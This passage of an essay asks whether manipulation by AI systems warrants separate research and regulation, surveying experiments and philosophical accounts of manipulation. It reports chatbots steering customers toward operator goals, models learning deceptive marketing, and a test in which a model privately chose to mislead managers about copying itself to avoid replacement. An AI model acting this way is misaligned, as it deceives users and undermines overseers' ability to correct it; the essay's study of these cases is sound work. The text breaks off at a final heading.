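# Does manipulation by AI systems deserve separate attention from manipulation by humans?

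## The question and the argument it calls for

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's capacity to reason. People have always manipulated one another, and conversational software can now do the same, or something very like it. AI developers and lawmakers have begun to treat manipulation by AI systems as a separate subject, with its own experiments, pre-release tests and legal clauses, but not everyone agrees that it deserves separate treatment.

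Suppose a customer about to buy a used car asks the dealer's chat assistant whether to pay for an independent inspection first, adding, "I don't really understand how these things work." The assistant answers that the dealer's own team checks every vehicle, and that many customers in the same position "skip the extra inspection and feel great about their purchase."

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) produced this reply in an experiment reported in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios about fictional companies and had 15 language models play the company's assistant. Before setting any goal, they asked each model twenty times which of two options it would recommend, and kept a scenario for that model only if it clearly preferred one. They then made the other option the goal in the operator's instructions, which the customer never sees. Without a goal, the model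 playing the used-car assistant recommended the inspection. For the exchange above, they used the instructions to offer it 100 points if the customer bought without one, and asked it to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

Fourteen of the fifteen models went along with such goals. Nine models that anyone can download pushed the operator's option in 14% of replies when they had no goal, and in 54% when they were plainly instructed to get the customer to take it. Some replies also turned the customer's own remark into a reason for taking that option. The goal increased the rate of such replies by about 10 percentage points more for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it was no issue. On average, there was no such extra increase for customers who knew little about the product, like the buyer in the used-car exchange. Jiang and colleagues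 invented the customers, so the experiment measures only what assistants write, not how it affects real buyers.

A human salesman could have typed the same sentences, and many have said similar things. What, if anything, changes because a machine wrote them?

### Three questions in one

People who ask this may want to know whether the assistant does the same thing as the salesman, or something different that is only loosely called "manipulation". They may want to know whether AI manipulation is morally worse, so that the assistant wrongs the customer more than a salesman would by using the same lines. Or they may want to know whether AI manipulation should get its own research, rules or funding.

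Writers on the subject often move from one of these to another without argument. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, complain that much of the literature stipulates that a technology is manipulative and then assumes that it must be immoral, although manipulation might sometimes be harmless or even desirable. Showing that something is immoral also doesn't show that it needs a law. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that some forms of manipulation and deception remain legal, such as adultery and coaxing children to eat vegetables with promises of rewards, and that a legal wrong requires proof of some harm beyond a social wrong.

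Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Telephone fraud is the same crime as fraud by letter and need not cost the victim more, but the police need methods against it that do not work on letters. Someone could also think that a machine's flattery wrongs people in a way that no human flattery can, but that the wrong is too slight to spend money on. Only the question about research, rules and money is about what to do, and the other two matter as possible premises in answering it.

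### The vocabulary

*Persuasion* is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. *Rational persuasion* offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. An assistant would be persuading rationally if it openly argued for skipping the inspection and stated its price and the faults it usually reveals. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, though philosophers dispute whether it is unfair because it is hidden, because it bypasses reason, or because of something else.

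*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief. The assistant's line about other satisfied customers looks deceptive, since the experiment supplied no such customers, though whether a language model does anything deliberately is disputed. El-Sayed and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, which doesn't require a lie. A seller can play on a buyer's anxiety to hurry the decision without causing any false belief. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines *coercion* as changing the incentives attached to someone's options by threatening and imposing costs, as when a dealer threatens to keep the deposit unless the buyer signs today.

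*Process harm* is the harm or wrong of being manipulated, whatever the result. *Outcome harm* is a bad result, such as lost money, worse health or a choice against the person's own interests. If the uninspected car turns out to be sound, the buyer has suffered only process harm. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Rules can target either harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

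A shopping experiment shows how hard it can be to infer outcome harm from steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, against 22.4% with the search page, and few of them noticed the steering. Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. People the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as the rest, and only about 5 percentage points fewer kept them after learning about the promotion. Most people would probably call the hidden steering a process harm, but it is much less clear that anyone ended up with a worse book.

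The last term is the *human baseline*, meaning what human persuaders or manipulators achieve in the same situation. Salvi and colleagues compared their chatbot only with a search page, so nobody knows how many sponsored titles a human bookseller on commission would have sold. This gap is common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of evidence on AI risks, tabulates seven representative experiments on AI influence, and only three of them include a human comparison. Without one, a large effect may be specific to chatbots or may be one that human salespeople would also produce.

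### Four ways an AI system can be involved

"AI manipulation" covers any manipulation in which an AI system produces the influence, and that takes in some very different situations.

A person can use the system as a tool, as criminals do when they generate messages to get money or passwords from people. The person chooses the aim and the victim, and the system writes the messages.

A company can design a product to steer its users, as with the used-car assistant and the bookshop. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking version in which the company's instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71% of the time.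 These tests also had no human buyers.

A system can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates such behaviour from obedience by comparing models instructed to deceive with models given only an incentive to. Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived readily on instruction and much less on incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed highly deceptive without any instruction. An honest company could safely deploy a model that lies only on request, but would face more risk with one that lies whenever it has an incentive to.

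An AI system might also pursue aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a transcript of a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3, a model from Anthropic, to defend its goal at all costs, and then showed it messages suggesting that its managers would replace it. In its private reasoning, the model decided to be vague and redirect the managers' attention. It then told them that it could not copy itself. Because the researchers supplied the aim, the transcript is evidence about how a system with such an aim might behave, but it doesn't show how a system would come to have one.

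The distinction matters because different people would have to act. The police can pursue a fraudster, and a consumer regulator can pursue a car dealer. If a developer's training produced the manipulation by accident, there may be no guilty intention to pursue, and testing before release matters more. For systems with aims of their own, the problem becomes keeping control of them. The boundaries do blur. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the plainest instruction asked only for the sale, and the models turned to the customer's money worries without being told to. Still, a striking result about sponsored flights is weak evidence about systems that resist replacement, so advocates of separate attention should say which situation they have in mind.

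### The argument in five claims

Anyone who thinks that AI manipulation deserves separate attention needs something like the following.

1. AI systems manipulate people.
2. This manipulation harms or wrongs people.
3. It differs from human manipulation in a way that bears on what to do.
4. General measures against manipulation miss that difference.
5. Separate attention would do enough good to justify its cost.

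The argument needs all five claims to hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33% (0.8^5). This calculation is a simplification, because the claims can hold to different degrees and "separate attention" can mean a small research grant or a new statute. A grant can be worth making on the chance that the claims hold, but a statute needs a stronger case because it binds everybody.

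The sensible response depends on which claim fails. If AI systems manipulate people harmfully but do not differ from salesmen in any relevant way, the sensible response is to put more effort into countering manipulation in general. If there is a relevant difference but consumer law already covers it, the response is to enforce consumer law.

El-Sayed and colleagues think that conversational AI brings a new risk profile, partly because a chatbot can adjust its tactics to a person's replies during a conversation. That distinguishes chatbots from billboards, but salesmen have always done the same. They also say that no human reviews the vast number of conversations between users and AI systems. This looks like a more promising difference from human manipulation, since no sales force could hold that many conversations.

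Early evidence on general measures is mixed. In the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, both borrowed from ordinary online retail, lowered the share choosing sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that one short request from the user for a plain comparison, an old defence against pushy sellers, removed the effect in every model. The paper identifies no such remedy for harmful sponsored products, so the case for special measures may be strongest there.

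The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures to limit manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. An AI tutor, for example, would be worse at teaching if it were never allowed to appeal to a pupil's feelings.

### Two shortcuts

The popular argument that AI needs special rules because it is persuasive leaves out the other four claims, even if we grant, generously, that persuasiveness is enough to show that AI systems manipulate. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) come close to arguing this way in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people decisions to make with an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden aim, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions, against 28% or 36% with a neutral adviser (the paper gives both figures). From this they infer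 an urgent need for regulatory frameworks. But the decisions were hypothetical, no human adviser took part, and the experiment did not test whether existing rules on sales and advice would cover the case or whether new ones would work. New rules may well be a good idea, but the experiment supports only the claim that AI systems can steer people towards bad choices.

Treating persuasiveness as manipulation was generous because the two can differ. Chatbot conversations have also reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which few would want to forbid. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or choices.

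The fact that manipulation is old is no reason to do nothing about it, just as the age of theft is no reason to ignore theft. Jongepier and Klenk grant that manipulation is as old as mankind but still give reasons for special concern, including how much of life people now spend with machines and how hard it is to tell who is behind the influence. Those reasons may or may not hold up, but the age of manipulation alone does not refute them. A better objection would be that the old defences, such as consumer law and a buyer's ordinary suspicion, still work against chatbots. This objection denies that general measures miss anything, so it needs evidence about the defences. Even with that evidence, it would defeat only the case for *separate* attention, since a person can think chatbots no different from salesmen and want much more done about both.

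Whether a form of manipulation is new and whether it is important are separate questions. Fraudulent email is a familiar confidence trick in a newer medium, but it is urgent because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges AI very likely to have contributed to its recent growth. Another form seems distinct but minor. When Jiang and colleagues told AI assistants that their goal was company policy, approved by management and the legal team, some gave this to the customer as a reason to agree, one Google model in 29% of its replies. Few salesmen would think of doing that, and it probably alerts most customers that the company wants something. But not all such replies were trivial, since one urged a patient with back pain to go ahead with spinal surgery without a second opinion.

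## What manipulation is and whether a machine can do it

The argument's first claim is that AI systems manipulate people. Checking it requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one even when the manipulator is human.

Manipulation is hard to define partly because it takes many forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans, and lists ten tactics he might use, such as exaggerating the advantages of his option, making her feel guilty, nagging her or threatening to sulk. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), tells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Most people would call all of this manipulation, so a definition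 has to cover deception, emotional pressure and conditioning.

"Influence that bypasses or misuses a person's capacity to reason" roughly covers Irving's tactics, but it is too vague to settle disputed cases. If "bypasses" means that reasoning plays no part, as in popular stories about hypnosis and subliminal advertising, then none of his tactics qualifies, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, then a gruesome anti-smoking picture is manipulation, and so is wearing a suit to a job interview. The main accounts fall between these two readings.

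### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides, such as a fear, a desire or a common bias. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Lying is one way to do this. For example, someone who wants his partner to clean the house can pretend that her mother is coming to visit. He can also manipulate her without changing her beliefs, by quietly playing on her guilt.

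This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A robber, for example, wants the victim to notice the gun. It also fits the used-car assistant, whose customer never sees the operator's goal.

The best counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may see exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's own digital case, Zaire is an expert in online marketing with no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

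Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. They add that people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other. That second point is a factual claim about people, and Zaire's story, though invented, is plausible.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends partly on how alert the customer is, when it should depend on what the salesman does. If the salesman asks a buyer to imagine what colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer sees through the appeal to pride, the account implies that no manipulation has taken place. Klenk worries that this shifts the burden onto victims, and that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can answer that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed, as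 pickpockets sometimes fail to steal. But that answer doesn't cover Mike, who hides nothing and succeeds.

Influence can also be hidden and harmless. In Klenk's example, a patient under anaesthetic doesn't notice the nurse assisting at the operation, but nobody would say the nurse manipulates the patient. This is a counterexample to the slogan "manipulation is hidden influence", but not to the full definition, because the nurse neither conceals her work nor exploits a weakness. A school cafeteria that puts salad at eye level so that pupils eat more of it is a harder case. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulation, though a benefit might justify it.

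### Trickery

Noggle treats manipulation as trickery in a broad sense. On his 1996 account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or a fixation on something that hardly matters to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello.

On Noggle's account, whether a belief or emotion is faulty depends on the manipulator's own standards. Someone who repeats a false rumour is therefore manipulating if they know it is false, but not if they believe it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes the account as "influencer-centered". This makes it awkward to apply to software, which may have no view about which emotions suit a situation.

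Pressure is the main problem for the trickery account even among humans. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. Carola is presumably frightened, and if the threat is real, fear is the right response. Mark has manipulated her without trying to give her any faulty state of mind. Klenk also describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. He calls this manipulation too, although the voters' new beliefs are all well supported.

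The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle widened his account in 2025. He now defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and he counts pressure as manipulation because it gets people to act against their own better judgment. According to the encyclopedia, this explanation of pressure may not convince people. Carola's case gives a reason for doubt, because her better judgment may recommend eating a bad lunch to stop her husband from harming himself.

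### Carelessness

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. We can ask whether the influencer would have dropped the method if it had not shown the other person any reasons. Mike would have kept up the guilt trip because it was working. The politician offers good arguments only because they win votes. Klenk compares the manipulator with a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true.

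Klenk's account covers hidden and open manipulation, trickery and pressure. One objection is that it covers too much. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview wants the panel to think well of her, and probably doesn't consider whether one day's clothes are evidence of anything. By Klenk's definition, she manipulates the panel. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he expects parents to manipulate young children quite often and usually permissibly.

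But accepting Klenk's account makes the second claim of the five-claim argument harder to defend, though the first then needs almost no defense. The broader the definition of manipulation, the easier it is to show that AI systems manipulate, and the less informative that finding is about harm.

### Whether a manipulator has to mean it

The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted by Jongepier and Klenk, imagines someone who apologizes for manipulating a friend, then adds, "I didn't realize I was manipulating you", and insists that she would never have done it had she known. The apology is peculiar because it is hard to see how anyone could manipulate a friend by accident, as they might tread on a friend's foot.

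Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that might explain the oddity. The *general* intention requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The *specific* requirement is that a manipulator must have a particular intention, such as, on Noggle's account, the intention to make the other person's beliefs or emotions go wrong.

If manipulation always requires intention, and machines have no intentions, then machines never manipulate anybody. People do, using the machine as an instrument, like a telephone. Jongepier and Klenk allow that a better instrument might make manipulation more effective or more consequential, but whether an act is manipulation would depend only on the person behind it. AI manipulation would then not be a distinct kind of manipulation, and the case for separate attention would have to rest on how good the instruments are.

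Some human cases cast doubt on the specific requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Baron herself requires only that manipulators aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about the means, and that she thinks they can be unaware of having this aim. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, plausibly to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious wish to do so. Young children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

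None of these examples challenges the general requirement. Joan and the children have aims, even if unclear ones, so their cases don't show whether software that may have no aims can manipulate.

Influence that looks manipulative although nobody intended it threatens the general requirement of intention. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps whichever works better. Software can run the whole process unattended. A designer who wants only a "good" page may end up with one full of "dark patterns", which are designs that exploit people's habits and mistakes. This can happen without any manipulative intention on the designer's part, since the software only compares the two versions' results.

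Someone who keeps the requirement can call such influence "manipulation-like", a label the encyclopedia credits to Sven Nyholm, and treat the problem as just as serious. Or they can blame the designer for not taking enough care, which extends Baron's recklessness from the speaker to the designer. Neither response is unreasonable, but blaming the designer fails if the designer took every reasonable care and the page still came out the same.

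### An account without intention

The paper *Manipulative Machines*, summarised in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), offers a more radical answer. Its example is an imagined engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that users will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows people extreme-right videos urging insurrection, next to adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are appalled, but they all keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet the appalled viewers, at least, seem to have been manipulated.

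The simplest account that gives this result is too broad. It drops intention altogether and counts any influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making as manipulation. Suppose Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him without any reasoning on his part, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

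The philosophers therefore add that the behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and that this tendency must partly explain why the behaviour exists. The algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because such videos keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks the way it does.

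This revision is attractive because it replaces a question about the inner life of software with one about its history. An investigator could change what the training rewards, train the system again, and see whether the behaviour stops. One worry is that the account still relies on the idea of bypassing reason, which was too vague to begin with. Another is that the added condition may count too much as manipulation. A baby's cry presumably evolved partly because it moves parents without argument, yet few people would call a newborn manipulative. A defender could reply that parents have excellent reasons to respond to a crying baby, but the account would then need some standard of good reasons, which would make it more like Klenk's.

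### Four things to measure

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write as computer scientists who want a concept they can test. They study manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They propose no single definition, but identify four dimensions that definitions draw on and ask how to measure each.

A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can study incentives with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of which things affect which. For example, a feed might choose a post, observe the reaction and receive a reward when the user engages. If the choice of post affects the user's later mood, and that mood affects later rewards, the diagram has a path from the choice to the reward through the user's mood. The system therefore has an incentive to change that mood.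 The incentive matters more when training rewards engagement over months, because no feed can addict a user in a single step. These diagrams are hard to draw because it is often unclear which things to include as separate variables, and in 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied the method to a language model. An incentive also does not prove manipulation, since a system may fail to act on it.

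A system *intends* an effect, in this sense, if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One proposed test asks whether the system had alternatives and chose an action that was at least as good as any other by its own model of the world. Another is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The first test requires access to the system's model of the world, which in a language model is hidden inside the network. Researchers also disagree about how much planning is enough to count as intent.

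*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users whether they are aware of this, but users often have a wrong idea of how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict its behaviour. They would still have to decide which gaps in understanding matter, since a user may know that a feed is personalised but not know what its training rewarded.

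Carroll and colleagues suspect that manipulation must be covert. They reason that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case doesn't fit. She may know exactly what her father is doing, yet it would be strange to say that he reasoned with her. He didn't coerce her either, if coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable choice, because she could still have gone to New York.

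*Harm* is the hardest to measure neutrally. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, which requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. For a feed, the comparison might be with posts in random order, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no feed. People's tastes and opinions change anyway, and researchers make a value judgment when they decide which changes count as damage. But if harm were dropped and all intentional influence counted as manipulation, a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulating them. The five-claim argument gives another reason to keep harm separate from manipulation, because including it would make the second claim true by definition.

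### Three cases

We can now apply the accounts to the same examples. The first is a chatbot that flatters. Its developer trained it on users' ratings, and users gave higher ratings to praise. It now tells a man that his hopeless business plan is brilliant, though nobody instructed it to flatter. Here it matters only that training can produce such results. How it does so is part of the question of what sets AI apart.

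The second is a persuader, a chatbot that a campaign has told to win people over to a policy. It is open about which side it is on, and it answers every doubt with many factual claims, some of them false. Messages dense with factual claims have been the most persuasive in experiments, so the case is realistic.

The third is a feed that was rewarded in training for the time users spent on it, and that promotes posts that make people angry. Carroll and colleagues think real systems may have learned something similar, because platforms have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. They concede that other dynamics on a social network could explain part of the pattern.

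| Account | Flattering chatbot | Flood of facts | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because nobody intended it | Yes, if someone knew of the falsehoods | No, because nobody intended it |
| Trickery | No, because nobody attempted it | Yes, if someone knew of the falsehoods | No, because nobody attempted it |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes, even if every fact is true | Yes |
| No intention needed | Yes | Doubtful, because readers weigh the facts | Yes |

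These verdicts assume that the software has no intentions of its own. Neither the hidden-influence account nor the trickery account counts the flattery or the angry feed as manipulation. Both count the persuader if somebody knew that it was spreading falsehoods, but not if the falsehoods were honest errors. Without the intention requirement, the flattering chatbot would count under both accounts, because the man cannot see that the praise comes from other people's ratings and his new belief about his plan is false. The feed would be a less clear case. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir her up and still comes away resentful. The influence isn't hidden from her, and her anger isn't faulty if the posts describe real outrages.

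The account in *Manipulative Machines* gives nearly the opposite result. The flattery and the angry posts are there because they work on people. The persuader's readers weigh what they receive, so it is unclear whether anything bypasses their reasoning, unless they receive too much to check.

Klenk's account counts all three cases as manipulation, but only under some assumptions about the companies. One is that the developer wants users to come back and has not asked whether the chatbot's praise gives them any reason to. If the developer had tested for flattery and tried hard but failed to remove it, the same reply to the same man might not count. The campaign's chatbot counts even if all its facts are true, as long as the campaign chose them only for their effect.

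Carroll and colleagues' dimensions help describe each case but don't settle whether it is manipulation. The flatterer's incentive is clear, but its intent is uncertain. The persuader is easier to interpret as planning towards an objective, and its aim is open, but its errors are hidden. The feed's incentive is also clear, but its harm depends on which alternative feed it is compared with.

Some AI cases count as manipulation under any of these choices. A company that gives its assistant a concealed sales goal, as in the used-car experiment, has an intention that an investigator could find. On most of the accounts, somebody manipulates the customer, though on some it is the company and not the machine. The same goes for fraudsters who use a chatbot to write their messages. So the first claim is fairly safe for AI as a tool and for products that companies design to steer people. The dispute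 about intention matters for manipulation that a system learned without anyone wanting it, which is also the kind that looks least like what a salesman does. A system with aims of its own might still meet the general requirement.

Any estimate of how much AI manipulation there is depends on which of these accounts is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor reads 1,000 replies from a chatbot. In 200 of them the chatbot flatters the user, and in another 100 it floods the user with facts. Of those 100, 30 contain falsehoods that the operator knew about. On the trickery account, the auditor should count 30 cases of manipulation, or 3%. On the account without intention, the count is 200, or 20%, if the floods are left out as doubtful cases. On Klenk's account, it could be all 300, or 30%.

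The auditor also could not get any of these numbers from the replies alone. Transcripts don't show whether a falsehood was deliberate, whether the developer took care, or whether the flattery persists because it earns high ratings, since these are facts about people and training. Transcripts only allow a count of tactics, such as flattery, guilt or false claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill, the source of Janice's story, suggests that applied ethics often needs no more than this. She would identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. An audit on those lines would report separately how often a chatbot flatters, how often it makes false claims and how often users know what it is trying to do.

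## Whether the same manipulation is worse when a machine does it

Counting how often a chatbot flatters people or makes false claims does not show whether flattery and lies are worse from a chatbot than from a person. Philosophers often approach this kind of question with a matched pair, two imagined cases that differ only in the feature in dispute.

Maya writes to her gym to cancel her £40-a-month membership. The reply says that her Tuesday class keeps asking where she is, and that it would be a shame to let everyone down. Nobody in the class has asked. Maya feels guilty, keeps the membership and pays another £480 over the next year without going once. In one version of the story an employee called Paul types the reply, and in the other a chatbot generates it, word for word. In both versions, the gym's owner has given the instruction to stop people cancelling and to make up whatever helps.

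Both versions count as manipulation on nearly every account, because in each the owner intends to influence Maya, hides the lie and doesn't care whether she has any reason to stay.

### The parity argument

The parity claim is that the two versions are equally wrong. The argument for it is short.

1. What makes manipulation wrong is the damage it does to the victim's autonomy or welfare.
2. Paul's message and the chatbot's message do Maya the same damage.
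3. So the chatbot's manipulation is exactly as wrong as Paul's.

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives two arguments that support the first premise. The Kantian argument is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist argument, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider, who probably knows less about that life. Maya knows why she stopped going to the gym and whether she is likely to start again, but neither Paul nor the chatbot does. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) also compares some manipulation to theft, and Maya loses £480 in both versions.

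Sunstein's test for manipulation also fits the argument. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he writes that words or actions can count as manipulative when they do too little to engage people's ability to think a choice over. We can apply this test to the gym's reply without knowing who or what wrote it. In *Manipulation*, the book that contains the two 2025 chapters, he lists eight cases and asks which are manipulative. The list includes an AI-driven video feed that seems to addict teenagers alongside a beach hotel that leaves its fees out of the advertised price and a father who reminds his adult child how much trouble it was to raise him.

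In *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), the ethicist Marcello Ienca comes closest to defending parity outright. After reviewing the literature, he concludes that manipulation through AI "is not qualitatively different" from manipulation between people in the physical world. He sets four requirements for manipulation: intention, an unequal outcome for the two sides, a lack of transparency and a violation of autonomy. A salesman can meet all four, and so can a company that uses a chatbot. Ienca does coin the term "digital manipulation" for influence through digital technology that is intentionally designed to bypass reason and to benefit the data processor or a third party more than the person whose data it is. But this is ordinary manipulation through a particular channel. He also argues that digital manipulation violates a right to cognitive liberty, roughly a person's entitlement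 to freedom of mind. If people have such a right, it is hard to see why a human manipulator would not violate it too.

Ienca's conclusion covers only cases with a person behind the technology, because his definition of manipulation requires intentional design. It leaves out a feed that has learned to enrage people without anyone wanting it to. He also thinks that some features of the technology may help it get past people's mental defences, which could make manipulation more likely and more severe, even if it is still the same kind of wrong.

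### Whether damage is the whole of the wrong

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, since manipulation for someone's own good also seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, too. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He improves her life and helps her keep to her own decision. Most people would probably excuse him, but it still seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it damages people's welfare or autonomy could answer that Irving briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy to protect it in the long run, or deny that he did anything wrong.

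Part of the wrong may lie in how Irving treats her. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". It also reports Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators take over a person's capacity to respond to reasons and use it for their own ends. Paul does this to Maya when he uses her concern for her classmates to keep her paying.

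On this view, the first premise of the parity argument leaves out the manipulator's attitude towards the target, which a chatbot may lack. Two stories from Sunstein's *Manipulation* show why that attitude matters, although he tells them to explain what a lie is. During the Second World War, a pastor told the future philosopher John Rawls, then a young soldier, and his comrades that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. Rawls assumed that the pastor knew this was false and was furious. Sunstein thinks he was angry at the pastor's contempt for his listeners. In the other story, a man from a mental hospital used to visit Sunstein's father at work and hand him a large, worthless cheque, assuring him that the funds were there. The man's words were false, but nobody would be angry at him as Rawls was at the pastor. If a chatbot has no attitude towards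 Maya, it is more like the visitor than the pastor in this respect, and she has less reason to feel insulted by it than by Paul.

The appeal to disrespect can weaken the case that machine manipulation is worse, because taken alone it suggests that manipulation by a machine is less wrong than the same manipulation by a human.

The usual reply is that the disrespect belongs to whoever deploys the machine. The gym's owner decided to lie to Maya and didn't care what she wanted, and that is disrespectful even if the two never spoke. Jongepier and Klenk's *Introduction and overview of chapters* (2022) summarises a chapter in which Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen find that companies designing online choices are typically indifferent to their users' aims, even when those aims match the company's own. In another chapter, Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland argue that political campaigns which target voters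 individually typically treat them as mere means, because the campaigners don't care whether the voters consent to being used.

On this reply, the owner shows Maya the same disrespect in both versions, but the two still aren't equal, because in the human version Paul adds his own. If she had mentioned that her mother was ill, Paul would have read that and carried on, while the owner would never have seen it. One could count Paul's persistence as an extra wrong, or find it more insulting that in the machine version nobody at the gym had to read what she wrote. Both reactions seem reasonable, and comparing the two versions doesn't settle which is right.

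Patricia Greenspan, whose view is also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two sides. On this view, manipulation by a chatbot could be worse than the same manipulation by a salesman. Customers have dealt with salesmen for centuries and expect some exaggeration from them. People agree much less about what a customer may expect from a chatbot, and someone who gets neutral advice from one chatbot may not expect another to lie to her. But this difference would shrink if people came to expect sales talk from chatbots too.

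### Somebody to blame

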